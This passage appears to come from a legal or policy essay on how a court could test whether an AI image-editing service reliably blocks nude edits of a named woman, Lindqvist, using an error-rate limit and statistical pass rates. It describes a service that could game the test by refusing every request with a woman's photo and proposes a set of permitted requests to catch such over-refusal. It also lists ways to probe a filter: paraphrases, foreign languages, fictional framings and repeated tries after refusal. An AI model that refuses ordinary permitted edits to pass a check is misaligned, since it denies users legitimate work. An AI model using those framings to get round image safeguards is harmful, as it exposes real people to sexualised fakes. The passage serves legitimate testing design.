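A tolerated error rate lets a court distinguish a company whose filter occasionally fails from one that barely tries. It doesn't excuse the ten failures it allows, because Lindqvist could still demand removal of every picture and claim damages for it. An order could instead demand zero errors, as HF 1606 in effect does, but no filter can guarantee that. A company would then have to disable image editing of people or accept that it will eventually break the order.

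The limit of ten failures works reasonably well with 10,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a service with a true failure rate of 0.05% would average five failures and pass about 99% of the time. A service with a rate of 0.2% would average 20 failures and pass about 1% of the time. A service exactly at the 0.1% limit would pass only about 58% of the time, so the court would have to allow a second, larger test before punishing a company for narrowly failing.

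The tester would also need to vary the attempts, using paraphrases, foreign languages, fictional settings, different photographs and several tries in a row after a refusal. Some prompts should remain secret so that the company can't train its filter on them. If users can attach adapters, the tester has to try those too.

A company could also pass by refusing every request that includes a woman's photo. To discourage this, the court could require a second set of permitted requests, such as changing the background of a holiday picture, and limit how many the service may refuse.

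Taken literally, the test would require someone to try to make thousands of nude pictures of Lindqvist. A court could avoid this if the company blocked nudification of every real person, because the tester could then use photographs of consenting adults. A block that worked only for Lindqvist would still need some tests with her face. Those tests would require her consent, isolated computers, and prompt deletion of any picture that got through.
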